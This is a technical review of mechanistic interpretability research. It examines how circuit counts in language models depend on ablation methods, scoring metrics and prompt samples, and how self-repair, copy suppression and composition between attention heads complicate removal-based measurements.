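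Yavuz calls the flipping sets sufficient because they are enough to change the answer. In this report's terms they are breaking sets, because replacing their activations moves the prediction away from "Scar". If two disjoint groups of neurons can each flip the answer, "Scar" depends on both groups keeping roughly their normal values, as in the toy example with a threshold of 5. The disjoint pairs are therefore evidence of two ways to steer the model towards "Simba", but not of two circuits that can each produce "Scar".

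Yavuz's measurements could also provide the number of sufficient sets, although the preprint doesn't report it. Keeping four of the 12 neurons at their normal values is the same as replacing the other eight, and the 4,096 results include that case. In the questions with no disjoint flipping sets, replacing only neurons outside a flipping set can't flip the answer. Each flipping set is therefore also enough to keep the answer "Scar" when the others in the group of 12 are replaced, as long as the rest of the network runs normally. In four questions, replacing all 12 neurons didn't flip the answer, so the model could produce it without their normal activations.

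Disjoint flipping sets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results and presents the pattern as exploratory.

Arithmetic may explain much of the link between small margins and disjoint flipping sets. If the effects added up, a group would need a total effect of more than twice the margin to contain two such sets, which is easier when the margin is small. In Qwen3-1.7B, where these pairs were rarest, the median group reduced the margin by 1.5 times its original size, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 times in the other models. If we read the pairs as breaking sets, they suggest that an uncertain answer depends on more things going right, which is less surprising than an uncertain answer having more circuits behind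 it.

The groups had nearly the same effects on rephrased versions of their questions, but typically reduced the margin by only 9% to 18% on other two-step questions. However, activations copied from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" and doesn't require any information about Simba.

### How the count depends on the ablation

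In an earlier experiment, Yavuz found a group of neurons that looked important under one ablation and irrelevant under another. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But when Yavuz instead replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin barely changed.

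These neurons have almost the same activation on every question, typically differing from their own average by 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them therefore removes a near-constant value that the model relies on, while resampling replaces it with nearly the same value. Under zeroing, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sets that achieved half of the full group's effect, and eight of the ten questions had disjoint sets. Under resampling, the full group had no effect, so there were no such sets to count.

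The threshold mattered just as much. Yavuz first planned to count sets that removed half of the *margin*, but none of the 4,096 subsets did.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that even a network with a known algorithm can have two correct circuits. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only each token's position to an attention head. Positions don't depend on which characters appear, so the circuit can omit this edge under resampling, which leaves the information intact, but must include it under zeroing, which destroys the information. An earlier comparison judged three search methods that use resampling against the circuit that zeroing requires, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when judged against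 the resampling circuit.

For the "Mary and John" task, Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and means if it should explain only which name is chosen. The number of circuits for "the task" isn't defined until someone decides which of these the circuit should cover.

### How it depends on the score

A subgraph counts as a circuit only if its score is high enough, and small changes to the score can decide that. Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment:

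- the size of the parts
- whether to ablate whole components, edges or full paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove the original signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

They then tried other ways of testing Wang and colleagues' circuit for the "Mary and John" task, which had scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores. When they also limited the circuit to its specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating with resampled activations gave lower scores than ablating with means, and ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

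The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average margin by the model's average margin. Miller and colleagues also calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the first method gives a score of 100%. The percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, so the second method gives 137.5%.

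On single prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues took this wide spread to mean that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores mostly come from dividing by the model's own effect when that effect is small. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.31, the score is 3,100%, although the two differ by only 0.3. In their experiments, the worst relative errors occurred where the model's effect was near zero, while the absolute gap tended to be larger where that effect was large. The absolute gap is a fairer measure for individual prompts, because a rule that requires a good score on every prompt would reject some circuits over small absolute differences.

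### How it depends on the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a published circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and argue that it should come with a measure of uncertainty. They calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half of the mean. When they used gradient estimates from EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

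This variation also affects the circuits. They resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and searched each for a circuit. Pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. The overlap was about 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task where a year has to exceed an earlier one, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. They disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. The overlap was similarly low on the "Mary and John" task, at 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, so they are weak evidence that the model has two circuits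 for the task.

Méloux and colleagues do not treat instability as proof that a model has several circuits. If several exist, searches will probably return different ones, but results can also differ because the sample is small or the estimates are poor. Better estimates should reduce the variation from these last two causes.

Wu and colleagues tested this by changing how EAP-IG scores an edge. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ equal steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient there. The two scores are

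$$\text{EAP-IG:}\quad \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation changed at a steady rate. CEAP, a new method, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, and the gradients are 4 and 0. CEAP gives 4 because the whole change happened where the gradient was 4, while EAP-IG averages the two gradients and gives 2. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more. Some of the apparent variety of circuits was therefore measurement error.

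When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups of sentence templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that a circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in countless ways.

This may not conflict with the 0.80 overlap for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts and looked for one circuit per dataset, not per prompt. Wu and colleagues' conclusion also rests mainly on structure, though they give one case where a circuit from one prompt pushed the model towards the wrong verb form on another. Without systematic swaps between templates, their two groups could still turn out to be one class, as the circuits for rare and common words did in the Pythia models.

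### Why exact counts are out of reach

Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons, but a whole language model has too many components for anyone to do the same. A clever algorithm could avoid testing every subset, but there is probably no method that is always fast. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) used complexity theory to study circuit-finding problems and found that many are intractable, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time once networks are large. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network could be easier.

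Weaker goals take much less computation. Hadad and colleagues describe a method from Adolfi and colleagues that finds a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. It puts the components in some order and looks for a point where adding one more turns a failing set into a working one. Each test halves the remaining range, so about 16 tests would be enough for 46,080 components. But the method finds only one circuit, which may contain many unnecessary components.

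The list of circuits can also be too long to write down. If GPT-2 small's 156 heads and feed-forward blocks contributed equally and any 78 of them were enough, there would be about $6\times10^{45}$ minimal sufficient sets. The maximum number of disjoint sets, two, would describe that network much better.

For large models, researchers can realistically aim to bound the number of disjoint sufficient sets. Every disjoint set they find raises the lower bound, as when Oskin's searches from different starting points reached sets with no members in common. The size of the smallest known breaking set is an upper bound if the test is monotone. A search that finds no second circuit does not establish a bound.

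### What a reported count has to state

Two circuit counts are comparable only if both reports state what they counted, what they mean by "minimal", and which components they considered. Both must also give the prompts and token positions, the ablation, the score and its threshold, and the tokens the answer had to outrank. They must state whether the count is exact or a lower bound and, if they merged similar circuits, the rule they used.

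Yavuz recommends adding the model's original margin, because it affects how easily an answer flips, and a control that uses activations from other prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, though their own average was 0.561.

By these standards, "Qwen3-1.7B has two circuits for some answers" is not a usable result. A usable version would say that Yavuz tested every subset of 12 selected neurons at the last token, replacing their activations with those from the first step of the question. It would add that replacing all 12 flipped ten questions, and that for three of these, at least two sets with no neurons in common each put the intermediate name ahead of the right answer, while no smaller subset of either set did.

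## What removing components shows when others compensate

Many tests for circuits remove a component and measure the damage. Because of self-repair, that damage can understate what the component did in the intact run.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found this problem in GPT-2 small, where backup name movers start copying "Mary" once the regular name movers are knocked out. They saw a related pattern in the feed-forward blocks after the first. The model still did the task well when any one of these blocks was knocked out, but failed when all of them were. The remaining blocks may change their behaviour to compensate for a missing one, or several blocks may have been doing overlapping work all along. Removing one block at a time can't separate these two explanations.

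In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer and feed-forward block, they measured its direct contribution to the top token's logit. They then replaced its output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. The logit should fall by at least the direct contribution, because later layers also lose information. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less.

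To find out why, the researchers remeasured every later layer after each removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less after the removal. For removals at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

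The mixture depended on depth. Attention layers supplied much of the response to early removals, but at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the feed-forward blocks. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. So the compensation there consisted mainly of weaker opposition, and only slightly of other layers adding support.

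Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it could have contributed in GPT-2.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed one head at a time on ordinary text, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. They resampled the head's output from unrelated text and calculated

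$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

One study examined the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. For many heads in the later layers, it found self-repair, meaning that other components compensated when the head was removed. On average, this compensation was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head. Researchers therefore can't correct a removal test by multiplying its result by a fixed factor.

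Some self-repair occurred even when no later component existed. In Pythia models, only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

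Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.24-0.51=-0.27$, so almost half of the expected loss seems to have been repaired. But a rival with a logit of 10, to which the head contributed nothing, rises to 10.2. The margin therefore falls from 2 to 1.53, a drop of 0.47, which is almost the full 0.5. Normalisation can make the removal's effect on a token's logit look smaller, but it can't keep that token in first place.

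Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They capped the figure for each token between 0 and 100% to avoid extreme values, and treat the result as a rough indication. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The effect also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was resampled, and on all of them when it was set to zero.

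Neurons in the last feed-forward block accounted for another part of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the block, made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the neurons that compensated most had typically been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by adding $-0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

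### A head that opposes copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, opposes earlier components. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head does this whenever earlier components strongly predict a word already in the text. Keeping only this behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across ordinary web text.

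In the "Mary and John" task, the name movers make "Mary" the leading prediction, and head 10.7 then lowers that prediction. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the margin, other components add 2 and the suppressing head subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If an experimenter removes the name movers, the head no longer has a strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress. If its contribution drops to zero, the margin becomes 2. Removing the name movers then lowers the margin by only 1, although they contributed 3, and no component has added new support for "Mary".

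McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the real compensation works this way. They removed the three name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the margin before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Backup heads also contributed. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less to it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads subtract less and the backup heads add more.

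The two responses also depend on different information. The researchers stopped later heads from reading the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score for "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed, so they apparently don't respond simply to whether the answer is already present. It is still unclear what they do respond to.

Compensation can also work against the right answer. Head 10.7 normally suppresses the prediction of "Mary". Removing this head leaves the prediction in place, so the other negative head, 11.10, often suppresses "Mary" more strongly.

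### Recent measurements

In 2026, Oskin compared the expected and measured effects of removing components from a model the size of GPT-2 small. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 neurons and attention channels that contributed most lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of their combined direct contributions, respectively.

These percentages are based on logits, so normalisation may account for some of the shortfall. Oskin recommends using the margin for this reason, and reports that the same ratio was negative in the released GPT-2 when calculated from raw logits. The experiment also removed components in order of their contribution to the intact run. A backup that contributes almost nothing until something fails would rank too low to be among the 64, so the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall came from backups.

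Compensation can also make breaking sets larger. If the margin is 2 and every component contributes 0.5, removing four components reduces the margin to zero. If compensation halves the effect of each removal, it takes eight. The size of a breaking set therefore depends on how much the remaining components compensate as well as on how many components supported the token.

Larger models show a related pattern even when no components are removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tended to add a vector that pointed partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two vectors were equally long, the later one would cancel about a fifth of the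 earlier one. OLMo 7B learned this pattern during training, since it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues changed one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B before the next layer read it. Doubling the output made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction, and reducing it weakened this opposition almost in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer could write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. The same layer could therefore oppose an earlier one in normal use and partly replace it when its output was removed. The researchers warn that complete removal puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the replacement may come from a separate mechanism from the opposition.

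These results measure directions in the residual stream, so they don't show how much of a token's logit would recover. They also can't explain the backup heads or copy suppression in GPT-2, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two model families without the pattern.

### Three cases that one removal cannot separate

Networks can keep the same answer for different reasons after an experimenter removes a component. In each of the three hypothetical networks below, head A adds 3 to the margin for "Mary", and removing A leaves a margin of 2. In the first, B provides a parallel path that is already active before the removal. In the second, B is a backup that contributes only when A is missing. In the third, N opposes A's prediction, while C supports "Mary" whether or not A is present.

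| | Parallel path | Backup | Weakened opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the intact network | A +3, B +2 | A +3, B 0 | A +3, C +2, N −2 |
| Intact margin | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A removed, later components respond | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A removed, later components frozen | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B removed, or A and N | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When component B compensates for the removal of component A, B's contribution in the intact network shows whether it was already supporting the answer. This distinguishes a parallel path from a backup, but experimenters still have to check that the parallel path can produce the answer without A.

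Experimenters can then use path patching to change only A's direct path to the output, freezing all later components at their values from the intact run. With a parallel path, freezing makes no difference. In the other two networks, the margin is 2 when later components respond and 0 when they are frozen, so their response accounts for the whole difference. Experimenters should also freeze the final divisor, or normalisation will look like another source of support.

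Joint ablation can distinguish a backup taking over from opposition weakening. Removing B along with A eliminates the margin, because B was supplying the answer after A was removed. In the network with weakened opposition, also removing N has no further effect, because N had already stopped contributing. "Mary" survives there only because C supported it from the start. Weaker opposition can reduce the effect of a removal, but something else must still support the answer.

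Real models mix these cases. Removing the name movers in GPT-2 small activates backup heads and weakens the negative heads at the same time, so experimenters would have to test each later component separately. They would also have to repeat the tests on different text, because a label like "backup" describes what a head does on one task. Rushing and Nanda found that heads labelled as backups in the "Mary and John" task sometimes copy names in ordinary text when no heads have been removed.

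### What compensation supports

Many circuits do the same task only if the intact model has parallel paths that are each active and sufficient. A backup that takes over after a removal is evidence only that the model has a spare route. If components that opposed the token oppose it less after the removal, that is evidence for neither claim. The 70% recovery in Chinchilla combines added support with reduced opposition, so as a whole it can't count as evidence for many circuits.

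Defenders of the one-circuit view can include backups in the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did. This keeps the count at one, but partly by definition. Rushing and Nanda offer a better defence of circuit searches, arguing that a search only has to identify the components that matter. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when others partly compensate for their removal. Components near the cut-off could be wrongly included or left out.

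The idea that different circuits are samples of one mechanism fits the backup heads well. Rushing and Nanda took the residual stream that the name movers normally read and gave it to the backup heads, which then began copying names. Both sets of heads apparently respond to the same earlier signal, so the backups repeat the final step of one computation rather than reach the answer by a separate route. Perhaps the first head able to do the job normally does it, and its output keeps later heads from repeating the work. But Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that other heads don't seem to compensate when previous-token and induction heads are removed, so this explanation probably doesn't cover every step of a circuit.

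Compensation also fits the additive view, since later components adjust their contributions in response to what earlier ones have written. But compensation makes removing a component a poor way to measure its contribution.

### Whether standalone circuits are active in the intact model

Chen and colleagues regard their low-overlap circuits as part of normal operation, not as backups, but they can't establish this by running each circuit with everything outside it set to zero. Keeping only B gives a margin of 2 both in the network with a parallel path and in the network with a backup, where zeroing A activates B. Keeping only C in the third network also gives 2.

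The removal results don't supply the missing evidence of parallel paths, since neither of the two "Mary and John" circuits kept the model working after the other was removed. The search favours this outcome because its completeness term selects against a circuit whose removal leaves a working alternative, as removing one of two parallel paths would.

Oskin's sufficient sets have the same limitation. Two sets that share no members may each produce the token when everything else at that position is zeroed, but one or both could be inactive when nothing is zeroed.

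Researchers could test Chen and colleagues' claim in the intact model by replacing the values on one circuit's edges with values from a prompt that has a different answer. They would hold everything else fixed, measure the effect on the margin, and then do the same for the other circuit. If both circuits had a substantial effect on the same prompts, both would be active in normal operation. If one had no effect until the other was removed, it would be a backup, even if it worked well alone.

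## Composition across layers and the size of direct contributions

Later components respond to earlier ones even when nothing has been removed from the network. When one component reads another's output, which researchers call composition, their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Composition makes it harder to count the parts behind a token by the size of their direct contributions, because a component can be essential without contributing directly to the answer.

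### The induction circuit

The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how it operates in a model with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. The heads locate a position as in the "Mary and John" circuit, but here the induction head also copies the token it finds. Suppose the text mentions "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches another "D". A previous-token head in the first layer has left a record of "D" at the first "urs", so an induction head in the second layer can find "urs" and copy it to the output. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on which words usually go together.

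The previous-token head adds almost nothing to the logit of "urs". Its useful output is at the first "urs", but the model makes its prediction at the second "D", where the head only records the preceding token. Yet the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found relied entirely on the previous-token head's record to attend to the right position, and without it the copying fails.

Gradients can miss the same dependence. When an induction head gives nearly all its attention to one position, small changes to the key there hardly affect the attention. The derivative of an attention weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient method could therefore assign little importance to the token before the one attended to, even though the match depends on that earlier token.

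Suppose the previous-token head supplies a match signal of 1, and the induction head adds 3 times that signal to the margin.

| | Direct contribution | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0 | 3 |
| Induction head | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the two rows | 3 | 6 |
| Both removed together | | 3 |

The direct contributions add up to the correct margin, but the previous-token head's contribution is zero. Removing either head eliminates the whole margin, so the drops in margin from the two removal tests add up to twice the margin. For a chain of five components, each multiplying the signal from the one before, the drops would add up to five times the margin. Neither column shows how to divide the margin of 3 between the heads, and there may be no good way to do so, because neither head produces any of it alone.

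### Expanding the model into paths

Elhage and colleagues developed a way to trace contributions back through several layers. Their models had only attention heads, and they ignored normalisation. They first ran the model and recorded how much each position attended to every other. They then held those attention patterns fixed, which makes each head a linear function of the residual stream, because the head takes a weighted sum of the positions with fixed weights and multiplies it by a fixed matrix.

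Let $x_0$ be the starting vectors at all positions, $H_i$ the linear function for head $i$ in the first layer, and $G_j$ the function for head $j$ in the second. The residual stream after the first layer is $x_0+\sum_i H_ix_0$. The second-layer heads read that sum and add their own outputs to it. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, multiplying everything out gives

$$\text{logits}=Ux_0+\sum_i UH_ix_0+\sum_j UG_jx_0+\sum_{i,j}UG_jH_ix_0 .$$

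Each term is a path from the input to the output. The first path skips every head, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. The next two sums contain the paths through one head, and the last sum contains the paths through a head in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, there are $1+24+144=169$ paths.

In this expansion, a component's direct contribution is the sum of all the paths on which it is the last component. For second-layer head $j$, this is $UG_jx_0+\sum_i UG_jH_ix_0$, which combines 13 paths. Twelve of them also pass through a first-layer head, but the calculation attributes them only to head $j$.

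Feed-forward blocks aren't linear, so this expansion doesn't apply to them. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to complete residual networks using a generalised Taylor series, which approximates a curved function by a sum of simpler terms. They found that the number of paths grows at least exponentially with depth.

### Queries, keys and values

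The expansion of the logits leaves out what determines the attention patterns. Before softmax, the attention score from position $p$ to position $q$ is $x(p)^{\mathsf T}W_{QK}\,x(q)$, where the matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. If one earlier head has added $h$ to the starting vector at each position, the score becomes

$$x_0(p)^{\mathsf T}W_{QK}x_0(q)+h(p)^{\mathsf T}W_{QK}x_0(q)+x_0(p)^{\mathsf T}W_{QK}h(q)+h(p)^{\mathsf T}W_{QK}h(q).$$

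In the second term, the earlier head changes the later head's query (query composition, or Q-composition). In the third term it changes the key (K-composition), and in the last it changes both. The induction circuit uses the third term. The query comes from the second "D", and the key at "urs" includes information about the first "D" from the previous-token head.

An earlier head can also change the value that the later head copies, which is called V-composition. It produces the terms for paths through two heads in the expansion of the logits. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it moves information as a single head would. For example, if one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, the pair could attend to the subject of the previous clause.

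GPT-2 small uses all three kinds of composition in the "Mary and John" task. The previous-token heads change the keys of the induction heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes V-composition between head 3.0, which detects duplicates, and head 7.9, an S-inhibition head. The S-inhibition heads then change the queries of name movers such as head 9.9. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the S-inhibition heads' most important effect is missing from the list of paths, because it is already part of the name movers' attention patterns.

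### Scoring composition from the weights

Researchers can look for composition without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues compare what an earlier head can write with what a later head can read. For K-composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F},$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines a head's value and output weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, the later head's $W_{QK}$ is transposed, and for V-composition its $W_{OV}$ takes the place of $W_{QK}$. The score lies between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape, since these also overlap a little.

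"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first reported that, in its two-layer model, the induction heads had significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. It later disclosed that a software bug had caused the code to calculate a different quantity. The corrected scores still showed strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit was more complex than the first diagram showed.

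*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked these scores during training. In later stages, the heads that had become induction heads composed less with first-layer heads outside the induction circuit, which suggests that they became more selective about what they read.

The score also depends on how strongly a head writes in each direction, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out. Suppose the later head reads only one direction. If the earlier head writes with strength 1 in that direction and 1 in another, the score is $1/\sqrt2=0.71$. If the strength in the other direction rises to 10, the score falls to $1/\sqrt{101}=0.10$, although the signal the later head receives hasn't changed. A high score shows only that two heads can communicate, not that they do so on a particular prompt.

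### Removing paths by length

A virtual head isn't a separate part of the network that an experimenter can switch off. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a chosen length by running the model several times with the same attention patterns:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns, but save each head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream. Only the path that skips every head reaches the output.
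3. Run it again, and add the outputs saved in the previous run to the stream. Because those heads read only the starting vectors, this run includes the paths through one head but none through two.
4. Repeat the third step to allow paths through one more head each time.

The fall in loss from one run to the next shows how much the newly added paths improve the predictions. In the two-layer model, the paths through two heads made only a small difference. Among the paths through one head, those through second-layer heads mattered more.

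The induction heads in the same model couldn't work without K-composition, and every run in this experiment used attention patterns that already included its effects. The experiment therefore shows only that V-composition was unimportant, not that the model hardly uses composition. Elhage and colleagues say this explicitly, and speculate that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

### Many long paths or a few short ones

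There are far more long paths than short ones, but each long path may contribute less. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. That gives $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3\times10^{13}$. The number that pass through exactly $k$ heads is $\binom{12}{k}12^k$, and the average path passes through about 11.

Suppose that each head on a path multiplies its size by $r$, and that all paths push in the same direction. The total size of the paths through $k$ heads is then $\binom{12}{k}(12r)^k$, and the average length weighted by size is

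$$12\times\frac{12r}{1+12r}.$$

This is 4.5 heads when $r=0.05$ and 1.3 when $r=0.01$.

| Heads on the path | Number of paths | Share of total size, $r=0.05$ | Share of total size, $r=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 1 | 144 | 3% | 37% |
| 2 | 9,504 | 8% | 24% |
| 3 | 380,160 | 17% | 10% |
| 4 | about 10 million | 23% | 3% |
| 5 or more | about 23 trillion | 49% | 0.6% |

A modest change in $r$ turns a model that works mainly through long chains into one that is close to a sum of separate heads. For short paths to contribute the most, paths must weaken with length faster than their number grows. There are 66 times as many two-head paths as one-head paths, so the one-head paths contribute more in total only if $r$ is below 1/66, or about 0.015. In a real model, $r$ would vary from head to head, and paths with opposite signs would partly cancel.

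The best-known measurement of this trade-off comes from image recognition. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) examined a network with 54 modules, each of which a path can pass through or skip. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 modules. The researchers measured the gradient that reached the input along paths of each length and multiplied it by the number of paths of that length. Most of the total came from short paths that made up 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a network with paths centred on 11.5 modules and concluded that only these shorter paths are needed.

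They measured how strongly the training signal flows through the network, not how much each path adds to an answer. For transformers, *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) also describes an ensemble of paths and reports that a path's effectiveness falls exponentially with its length. The paper hypothesizes that models with mostly long paths are less efficient.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measured how much the residual stream changes between layers. It found that the first and last layers of language models turn the stream by nearly 90°, while the layers between them make smaller, similar changes. The paper argues that the middle layers act as an ensemble whose errors average out, so adding layers reduces the error without adding new steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained simple classifiers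 to read information from the stream. The classifiers' accuracy rose quickly over the first half of the model and only marginally after that.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how many statistically distinguishable states the stream passes through. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, this number can be less than 5% of the number of layers. The paper warns against concluding that such models use only a few layers. That warning is sensible because, in an induction circuit, a small change to a key can redirect a later head's attention and change the prediction.

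These results make it plausible that much of a transformer's computation consists of many shallow contributions, as the additive view holds. But they don't show that its circuits are shallow, because similar layers can still depend on one another, and measuring the size of a change or the length of a V-composition path doesn't account for the steps that determine where heads attend.

### Large weights that don't separate the answers

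A component can also write strongly to the output without helping the model choose between answers. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found an example in a small transformer trained on elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory. The model used 128 numbers calculated for each curve to predict, with about 99% accuracy, whether the curve's rank was 0 or 1, which is roughly whether it has finitely or infinitely many rational solutions.

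The last feed-forward block had 512 neurons and made the largest direct contribution of any component. Konda ranked its neurons by the size of their readout weights and, separately, by how well their activations separated the two kinds of curve. A neuron's readout weight is how much one unit of its activation adds to the score for rank 0 over rank 1. The ten neurons with the largest readout weights all ranked outside the top 100 for separating the curves.

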